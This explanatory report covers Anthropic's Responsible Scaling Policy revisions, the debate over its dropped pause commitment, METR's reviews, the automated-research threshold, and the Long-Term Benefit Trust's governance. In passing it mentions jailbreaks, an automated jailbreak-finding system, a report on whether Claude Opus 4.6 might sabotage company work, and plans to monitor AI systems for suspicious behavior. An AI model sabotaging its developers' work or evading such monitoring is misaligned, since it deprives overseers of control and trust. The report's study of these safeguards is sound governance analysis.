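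The new version relaxed some of the requirements that Anthropic had missed. It extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the safety margin with informal estimates. It also dropped predefined tests, which Anthropic thought could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. Instead, Anthropic had to make a case that the model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company but made it harder for outsiders to tell in advance what result would count as crossing a threshold.

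The 2025 changes were narrower. The original policy committed Anthropic to defining the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Version 2.1 replaced this with a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards, because dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels.

Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards. The standard already didn't cover threats from highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) was more likely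 to cause this than theft. It also thought few employees could steal a model.

### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) explained why in an announcement the day the new version took effect. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and Anthropic thought some of the protections it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to provide.

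Its central argument is that if Anthropic paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. Critics dispute whether this excuses what many of them regard as a broken promise.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, the company commits to keeping or improving its ASL-3 protections. For models that could help make novel ones, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

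Under the much stricter industry-wide recommendation for novel weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that the model will not significantly help even well-resourced groups cause a catastrophe, whether they use it as customers or steal it. Anthropic expects this to require roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to stop states from stealing model weights. In the old policy, it corresponded to the ASL-4 security standard and was a company commitment. It now appears only among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

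Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 weakened the commitment to stronger future safeguards but did not lower any safeguard already in place. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and promises more only if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The finding covers the policy as of March 2026, not what Anthropic did afterward. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about the company's August Risk Report, notes that Anthropic has loosened biology safeguards on a public model this year.

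The rewrite, version 3.0, also removed the lower of the two thresholds for AI research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a full case that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing their own aims to an acceptable level. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that it was becoming harder to be confident of that. The rewrite moved the demand for a strong safety argument to the industry-wide recommendations.

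Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explaining why. It removed references to cyber operations too, although these had only ever been under assessment.

### When Anthropic would still pause

Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the remaining threshold for automated AI research.

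One is when Anthropic is ahead, meaning that it has developed such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed until it had one. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. It would then delay until, as far as it could judge, its overall protection matched or exceeded theirs.

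Neither duty applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic uses to justify the rewrite. The company also concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay. In all other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to the company.

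Under these rules, Anthropic still promises ASL-3 security for the biological-weapons model from the earlier example, so failing to control access to the weights would breach the policy. But the policy no longer requires the company to stop until it fixes the problem, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether it would stop. If the model could also help create novel weapons, Anthropic could release it without Security Level 4 and discuss the gap in a Risk Report. The company would have to delay only if the model also crossed the threshold for AI research and the conditions about competitors were met.

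### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling would require a gain of about 81-fold in one year. Progress has to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed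 significantly.

Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough to cross the threshold, because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double the results. In version 3.4, it also excluded cases where AI tools make progress far faster than it would otherwise have been but something else, such as a chip shortage, holds the overall pace steady, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has been hard to turn into something measurable.

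On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended share filing, in which the company based its determination on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The day before, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. Zinner, whose newsletter credits a bot as co-author, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

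Meeting the threshold activates several of Anthropic's own plans. The company must complete ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by employees or by AI systems. It must also test its models systematically for misalignment and report on all of this, subject to outside review. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to delay anything, because whether it must delay still depends on its competitors.

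### What the new instruments have produced

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic promises to report its progress but says the goals "are not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met two, by launching its most ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

In October Anthropic completed a harder goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal was to build an automated system that found jailbreaks at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic assessed the system itself, comparing it with bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. Williams and Freund's reservation about the Roadmap in general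 is that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and had published two by mid-November 2026, one in February and one in August. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses misaligned AI systems, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It covers both public and unreleased models, and includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment.

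These reports can contain unwelcome information. Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters, according to a headline in The Next Web. The company also wrote in the August report that its models may significantly help people trying to make novel weapons. The models did not meet the threshold for such weapons. That threshold once covered models that could "significantly help", but since May it has required a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

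Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models.

The policy requires outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or trust decide whether a report meets these conditions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive an almost unredacted copy and may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. The trust has been able to request a review since April, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August report.

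Anthropic has nevertheless let METR review some of its work. Shortly before version 3.0, Anthropic released a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR also examined a revised draft from March 3 and expected Anthropic to update the public version along the same lines.

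METR's May review, which found the misreported staff survey, was more critical. METR concluded that the February Risk Report's section on automated research did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk was very low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, examines the same section of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15, the report's cutoff date, was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Anthropic had said publicly that research was accelerating by less than a factor of two. Zinner recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version and thought the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still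 leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had seen extensive internal data and was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

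Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and he promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, so outsiders cannot check an important part of the basis for the determination Anthropic announced five days later.

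## Whether dropping the pause commitment broke a promise

Anthropic removed the pause commitment before any model had triggered it. Critics say removing it still broke a promise. They argue that Anthropic led people to treat the pause as binding, and that people relied on it when they chose jobs, supported the company or made policy. In the critics' view, Anthropic then changed the policy when keeping it seemed likely to hurt the company, so its other commitments deserve less trust.

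In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post subtitled "A Matter of Trust", Mowshowitz argues at length that dropping the pause commitment broke a promise. He adds that almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause when it would make no sense, just because it once said it would. Even if Anthropic was right to drop the commitment, it could still owe something to the people who believed it.

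### What Anthropic led people to believe

The first version of the RSP allowed Anthropic to revise the policy and made an exception for emergencies. A careful reader could have seen that the promise to pause had limits, so critics rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff said about it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for AI-safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast", as Odysseus had himself tied up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Habryka had approached these employees with an older complaint, that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI. He says some also told him that the company was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it fell short.

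These conversations were private, and Habryka is a critic of the company, but a similar exchange was public. When someone complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the commitment, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and Mowshowitz reported in April 2026 that it stood at about 0%.

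Hubinger has since said that he was only describing where the lines were and had never claimed that they wouldn't move. His words allow this reading, since the complaint he was answering was about clarity. But he was quoting a sentence that said "we commit to pause", which most readers would have taken to mean more than the company's current plan.

The best evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy. He wrote that the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment that deserves criticism, and included himself among those at fault. Thomas thinks critics take Hubinger's exchange out of context, but he expects employees did sometimes use the RSP to dismiss critics. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasons for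 the change, also found that the company had given the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

Not everyone at Anthropic gave that impression. Habryka says that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had consistently described the RSP as a weaker kind of commitment. Karnofsky wishes the original RSP had not looked so much like a promise to act alone.

Habryka also suspects that the stronger reading suited the employees who spread it, because it made working at Anthropic more acceptable to people worried about AI. Honest overconfidence would also explain their statements. Whatever their motive, there is strong evidence that Anthropic led people to treat the pause as binding.

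### Who relied on it

It is harder to show what people did because of the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, asked Anthropic's staff about several effects. He said the company had used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought it plausible that they had also helped attract investors, but could not confirm it.

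Thomas partly agreed. He said the RSP had played some role in recruitment, though he thought the talk about not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He would not discuss fundraising, but pointed out that Anthropic's first large investment round came well before the RSP. He thought voluntary commitments were supposed to make binding regulation more likely by showing that they worked.

Ruben Bloom, a colleague of Habryka's, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 not to worry because the company would not push the frontier. When that no longer held, he says, they pointed to the RSP instead. Bloom says they were justifying their decision to work at a company taking part in the AI race.

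Karnofsky accepts that there is probably some truth in such accounts, but he is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what and who made an important decision because of it. This is a fair challenge, because what employees told Bloom and Habryka shows that staff used the promise to reassure people, but not how many people took a job or made an investment they would otherwise have refused. People who did so may have little reason to say it publicly, especially if they still work at Anthropic.

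According to Mowshowitz, many people worried about AI had accepted RSPs as a compromise in which companies could keep building as long as they stopped when tests showed danger. Researchers and funders therefore put a lot of effort into organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, whose tests could show when a company had to stop. Habryka guesses that this strategy took about 60% of the AI-safety field's talent and money. Others in the discussion thought he was overstating it, and a METR employee said that few of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical safety.

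Williams and Freund note that company frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so dropping the pause commitment from the RSP did not by itself breach them. People who hoped that a voluntary promise to pause would become a legal duty have mostly been disappointed.

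### Whether the cost prompted the change

Karnofsky has been fairly open about what the old policy would have required. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing higher thresholds within two years, and that people understood the RSP to require protection against state-backed attackers then. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have a similar effect. He did not think Anthropic should slow down like that.

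So the company dropped the promise when it could foresee the burden of keeping it, but before it had to bear that burden. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for saying so in advance, which he considers more honest than quietly changing the rules just before a release. Karnofsky also denies that any sudden danger prompted the revision. He says the company was correcting design flaws and that he wishes it had done so much sooner.

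Thomas recalls that by January 2025, staff across the company could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy that spring, and both kept the pause commitment. Someone applying for a job in May would not have known that employees had been discussing a replacement for about four months. No decision had been made at that early stage, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the changes only shortly before their release, but Anthropic could have warned readers that the commitment was under review.

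Yudkowsky considers the episode typical. As far as he can recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive always "renege as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google because Google promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky thinks Google then broke its side of the deal.

His rule is too sweeping even for Anthropic. The company promised ASL-3 safeguards and introduced them in 2025. This took work from teams across the company, and Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks would be weaker without something like the RSP. But the company narrowed the matching security standard just before it took effect, so this example is mixed too. Anthropic appears willing to put work into safeguards that let it keep releasing models, but it has never shown that it would accept a long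 halt.

Yudkowsky also said that he had never had the slightest faith in the RSP and asked others to notice that he had been right. Readers looked for a written prediction and couldn't find one. Habryka replied that he had heard Yudkowsky make such predictions to a room of more than 30 people at a conference in 2024. The dispute affects how much credit Yudkowsky deserves as a forecaster, but not whether Anthropic broke a promise.

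### How much less to trust Anthropic now

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic no longer makes commitments, "only statements of intent", and he objects when its staff still use the word "committed". After the revision, Thomas wrote that the company was now "committed" to reporting on the risks of certain unreleased models. Habryka told him to say "intending" instead, because Anthropic had just explained at length why nobody should treat its policy as a fixed promise. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" as a compromise, but Mowshowitz rejected it.

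The disagreement over a word matters because fear of public anger was the main thing enforcing the old policy. No court could order Anthropic to pause, but employees and supporters would be furious if the company broke the commitment. Mowshowitz thinks the new goals put much less pressure on the company, since missing a target is less embarrassing than breaking a commitment.

Thomas answers that Anthropic does follow its published policies while they are in force, and that people should criticize it loudly when it fails to. He thinks the mistake was to treat those policies as permanent. If he is right, people can still rely on the company for things it is doing now, such as publishing Risk Reports. They have much less reason to rely on what it says it will do in several years if keeping its word would mean giving up its place at the frontier. Mowshowitz similarly has more hope that Anthropic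 will take a stand in a current dispute than that it will keep a promise to take one later.

### Karnofsky's defense

Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, helped METR develop the idea of RSPs in 2023 and joined the company full-time in January 2025. He argues that the policy was always a first attempt. He expected it to change fundamentally, and says he would never have agreed to one in which only the details could change. His writing from that period mentions escape clauses that would let a careful company proceed if a less careful one was about to overtake it.

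This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic violated its policy, but it doesn't address what employees said in conversation. Imagine a researcher who asked an employee in 2024 whether Anthropic would really stop, heard that the RSP bound it to do so, and took a job there. She could see from the revision clause that the company could change the document, but the employee had told her that the company would keep to it when it mattered, and she had good reason to give an insider's word more weight. Mowshowitz also points out that the first version set a higher bar for changing commitments than the company eventually applied.

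The defense based on the escape clause has a similar weakness. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including the risk from its own models, but it rewrote the policy instead. Karnofsky doesn't think it would obviously have been wrong to wait and use the clause, but he says teams needed to know whether to work on achievable improvements or on an ideal they could not reach.

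Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk. Concluding that a model had crossed a threshold could have severe consequences for the company, so the people assessing it had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. He prefers ambitious but achievable targets, and reports that describe the danger without triggering an automatic penalty.

Later events partly support him. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, and it might have been much slower to do so if the announcement had meant a pause. But Anthropic still has some reasons to slant the evidence. It was telling prospective investors, who may regard rapid AI research as good news, and METR had just criticized its public August report for understating the acceleration.

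The incentive problem is a strong reason to replace a badly designed commitment. It is also an uncomfortable defense for a company that asks for trust, because it implies that Anthropic could not be relied on to assess its models honestly when an honest answer would hurt the company. Habryka agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable. He concludes that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should never have published it and should be accountable for publishing it.

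### Kaplan's defense

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". He said it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the new policy was a U-turn. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist if it stopped in today's political climate.

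They may be right about the effects of a pause, which depend on what other developers would do. But competition excuses breaking the promise only if Anthropic could not have expected it in 2023. The company's founders had left one frontier developer to start another, so they knew they would have competitors. When METR introduced the idea of RSPs that year, it warned that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and recommended writing exceptions for that case. Anthropic included a narrow exception in its first policy, so it had seen the problem when it made the promise. It included a much broader exception in October 2024.

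Politics was harder to predict. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company had misjudged what the environment would be like by 2026. Many supporters of RSPs had hoped governments would turn the voluntary rules into law, which would have bound competitors too. That hope was reasonable in 2023, and its failure is a better excuse than competition alone. But Karnofsky says that weak political support was not a recent discovery, which makes it harder to explain why Anthropic kept the old language for so long.

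Some critics add that Anthropic helped create the conditions it now cites. I.M.J. McInnis, replying to Karnofsky, argued that political will partly depends on what AI companies tell the public, and that Amodei had spent years describing a pause as unrealistic. McInnis wrote that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up something important for human survival, the company should have been shouting about it. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation.

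By mid-2026 Anthropic had partly done this. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, within days of each other, and that Hassabis said he would support a pause. Each call depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and none specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

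Mowshowitz finds another gap in Kaplan's reasoning. Kaplan described a situation in which others go ahead and Anthropic adds no further risk. That might hold for a company in third place, but by early 2026 Anthropic was arguably in the lead. The new policy lets it reach a dangerous threshold first in a close race, in which case it couldn't say that the danger was already there.

### Whether other companies followed

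The broken promise could also do harm if it led other companies to weaken theirs. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. The institute wrote in its summary that reviewers believed this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the detailed findings, those words come from a single reviewer, who was writing specifically about Anthropic's retreat. Axios took the report as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

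Blaming Anthropic for the other retreats requires that they came after its own, and not all of them did.

| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2023 | Anthropic | Published the pause commitment, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| Oct. 2024 | Anthropic | Widened the exception to cover competitors without equivalent safeguards |
| Apr. 15, 2025 | OpenAI | Said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
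| Feb. 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the pause commitment |
| Apr. 7, 2026 | Meta | Published a new version of its framework |
| Apr. 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Updated its framework |

OpenAI introduced its clause allowing it to adjust its requirements ten months before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, so Anthropic's decision cannot have caused the change. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at once.

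OpenAI's clause resembles the exception Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, in its October 2024 policy. If one company copied the other, OpenAI more likely copied Anthropic. But the resemblance doesn't prove copying, because any company worried about careless competitors could have come up with a similar rule.

Meta and Google DeepMind are more likely to have followed Anthropic. Six and seven weeks after Anthropic's rewrite, they issued the frameworks that the panel graded. The timing is consistent with their having felt free to follow, but large companies may well have started drafting earlier, and both faced approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. The Future of Life Institute says Google voided pause commitments from earlier versions, so that change may predate the April text. There is no direct evidence that either company acted because Anthropic did.

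The reviewer may have meant something broader than copying. When the company with the best reputation for safety says it can't keep a promise alone, people have less reason to believe similar promises from anyone else. Mowshowitz expects the change to make others less willing to make sacrifices and to encourage those who want to press ahead regardless. Williams and Freund had worried in March that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

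The conditional promises also weaken one another. Suppose three developers each agree to keep strict safeguards unless a competitor drops them. If one does, the other two may lower theirs too, and each can say it is only responding to the others. Reviewers saw this pattern in all the developers' frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute warned that it encourages a race to the bottom. Anthropic helped make such conditions normal but shares responsibility with OpenAI, whose clause was in place well before version 3.0. In its two-page summary, the institute (2026) faults all four companies for retreating while publicly calling for a pause.

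### What would restore trust

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so dropping the commitment seemed a smaller loss to them than to other critics. In their view, the company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or left the promise in the policy and used the escape clause to avoid pausing. They thought the second option would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about the danger.

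They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a powerful warning, and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. A Risk Report that admits the danger is too high and explains why the company is going ahead would not have the same effect. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a clear line that triggers a halt, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

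Williams and Freund think Anthropic can rebuild trust mainly by doing what the new policy says. They also suggest promises it could keep whatever its competitors do, such as minimum staffing or spending for its published safety goals, or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability level. It could also promise to work with outside reviewers, which would encourage suitable organizations to form. All of these promises would burden Anthropic far less than a pause, so it could hardly refuse them for the reasons it gave for dropping the pause commitment.

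The index's panel wants Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. Bringing back the old wording would probably not satisfy those who feel misled, since the company could remove it again. Habryka would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he doesn't think the RSP should be its reason. He thinks a company that stopped for that reason would look as if it had trapped itself with a careless promise and was trying to hold everyone else back.

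Karnofsky and Thomas ask people to judge Anthropic by its Risk Reports and safety goals. Karnofsky concedes that the policy's text does little to make these documents good, and says it is an open question whether the goals will push the company as hard as the old commitments did. Thomas wants critics to test the reports' methods and criticize vague goals, and says he has three significant complaints about the policy.

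Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period even though doing so seriously hurts the company. He has asked his readers to remind him if he forgets.

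## The Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can overrule it

Anthropic's board approved the end of the pause commitment, so who chooses the board matters more to the company's future promises than the wording of its policies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make that choice, and the company presents the trust as a reason to believe that profit won't settle its most important decisions. Critics have doubted since 2024 that the trustees could win a serious dispute. The terms on which Anthropic went public resolved some of those doubts and strengthened others.

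### The 2023 design

In an ordinary company, stockholders can elect, remove and sue the directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that these powers push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed Anthropic's directors to consider other people's interests too, but gave those people no way to make them do so. Anthropic expected AI to have enormous effects on people who never sign a contract with an AI company, so it created the trust as a stockholder that would look after their interests.

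The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The three lawyers advised Anthropic on the design, so their account is well informed but not neutral.

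The Trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which means it serves an aim rather than particular people. Its aim is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. According to Morley and colleagues, this trust agreement gives the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. It gives no such right to members of the public who think the trustees have failed them.

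Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

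The trustees also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. They can then object or prepare, but notice alone does not let them block those actions.

The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has power only over who sits on the board, and the board oversees the chief executive. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted trustees to concentrate on extreme events, for example by ensuring that its leaders had good reasons to test models for catastrophic risks and not just to reach the market first.

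### Stein-Perlman's critique and the certificates

In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who later graded the company on AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms and that a large enough majority of stockholders could change them. If such a majority was easy to assemble, the trustees could use their power only in ways investors would tolerate.

Anthropic had disclosed the second point itself. Its 2023 announcement described "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees could also make significant changes by agreement with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. Neither account gave the size of the supermajority.

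Anthropic justified the failsafe by saying that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. The required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. This is a reasonable case for having some failsafe, but it does not answer the complaint about secrecy, since outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold protects the trustees without knowing what it is.

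Public records filled part of the gap. Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificates of incorporation from the State of Delaware and shared them in an online folder, which the software developer Willison (2026) described on his blog. The oldest certificate, from 2021, gives the company's purpose as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later ones, up to 2024, refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

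Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the thresholds for amending the trust before the listing. The site uses AI models to check its entries, so its figures deserve some caution. Until November 2025, stockholders needed either 75% of a defined pool of votes that excluded the trust's own shares, or an alternative that relied on majorities of the founders' stock and of the preferred stock. After that, according to Longterm Wiki, the general threshold was 85% of voting power, with an alternative that included support from 75% of the founders' voting common stock.

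A threshold of 85% is hard to reach, since anyone with more than 15% of the votes can block a change. But under the alternative route, the founders and the right investors might have been able to change the trust with much less than 85% of all votes if they agreed. Stein-Perlman's suspicion was therefore partly right, although the stockholders best placed to overrule the trustees seem to have been the founders. The certificates also omit some terms, because the trust agreement and the contract governing the trustees' access to information are separate documents.

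The trust appears to have been slow to use its power to choose directors. Longterm Wiki puts the "final phase-in date" in November 2024, which suggests that the trust could choose its full share of directors from then on. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined the board half a year later, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who was also nominated by the trust, joined after Hastings, according to Asia Today's *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임*.

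By delaying, the trustees risked having to recruit directors during a crisis. They may have been acting carefully, since good directors for a company like Anthropic are hard to find.

### Who the trustees and directors are

The first trustees included one well-known alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. They also included Jason Matheny, who ran RAND; Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity with close ties to effective altruism. Only Shah, who chairs the trust, is still a trustee. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, in September 2026.

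*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names four trustees and reports that the fifth seat is empty. The four are Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October.

Sources conflict about Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, but he had very probably left the trust by October 21. Anthropic does not seem to have announced his departure. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January, and in July Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* still listed him alongside Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, which made four trustees and one vacancy. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, relaying a Fortune report,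 says Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, so someone had left in between. Cuéllar is the only one of the four who is no longer listed.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership has shifted toward people with backgrounds in security, economics and public policy. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported that Shah explained Cuéllar's appointment by saying AI was becoming a defining factor in competition between nations.

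The trust now seems to have no specialist in alignment, though the original group had only one and was strong in global health and charity management. Bernanke probably knows more than any alignment researcher about how institutions behave in a crisis, but the trustees would depend heavily on other people's technical judgment if they had to decide whether Anthropic's evidence about a dangerous model was good enough. Stubbs would help, since he has written about how hard it is to reproduce research that uses AI, but he isn't an AI safety researcher.

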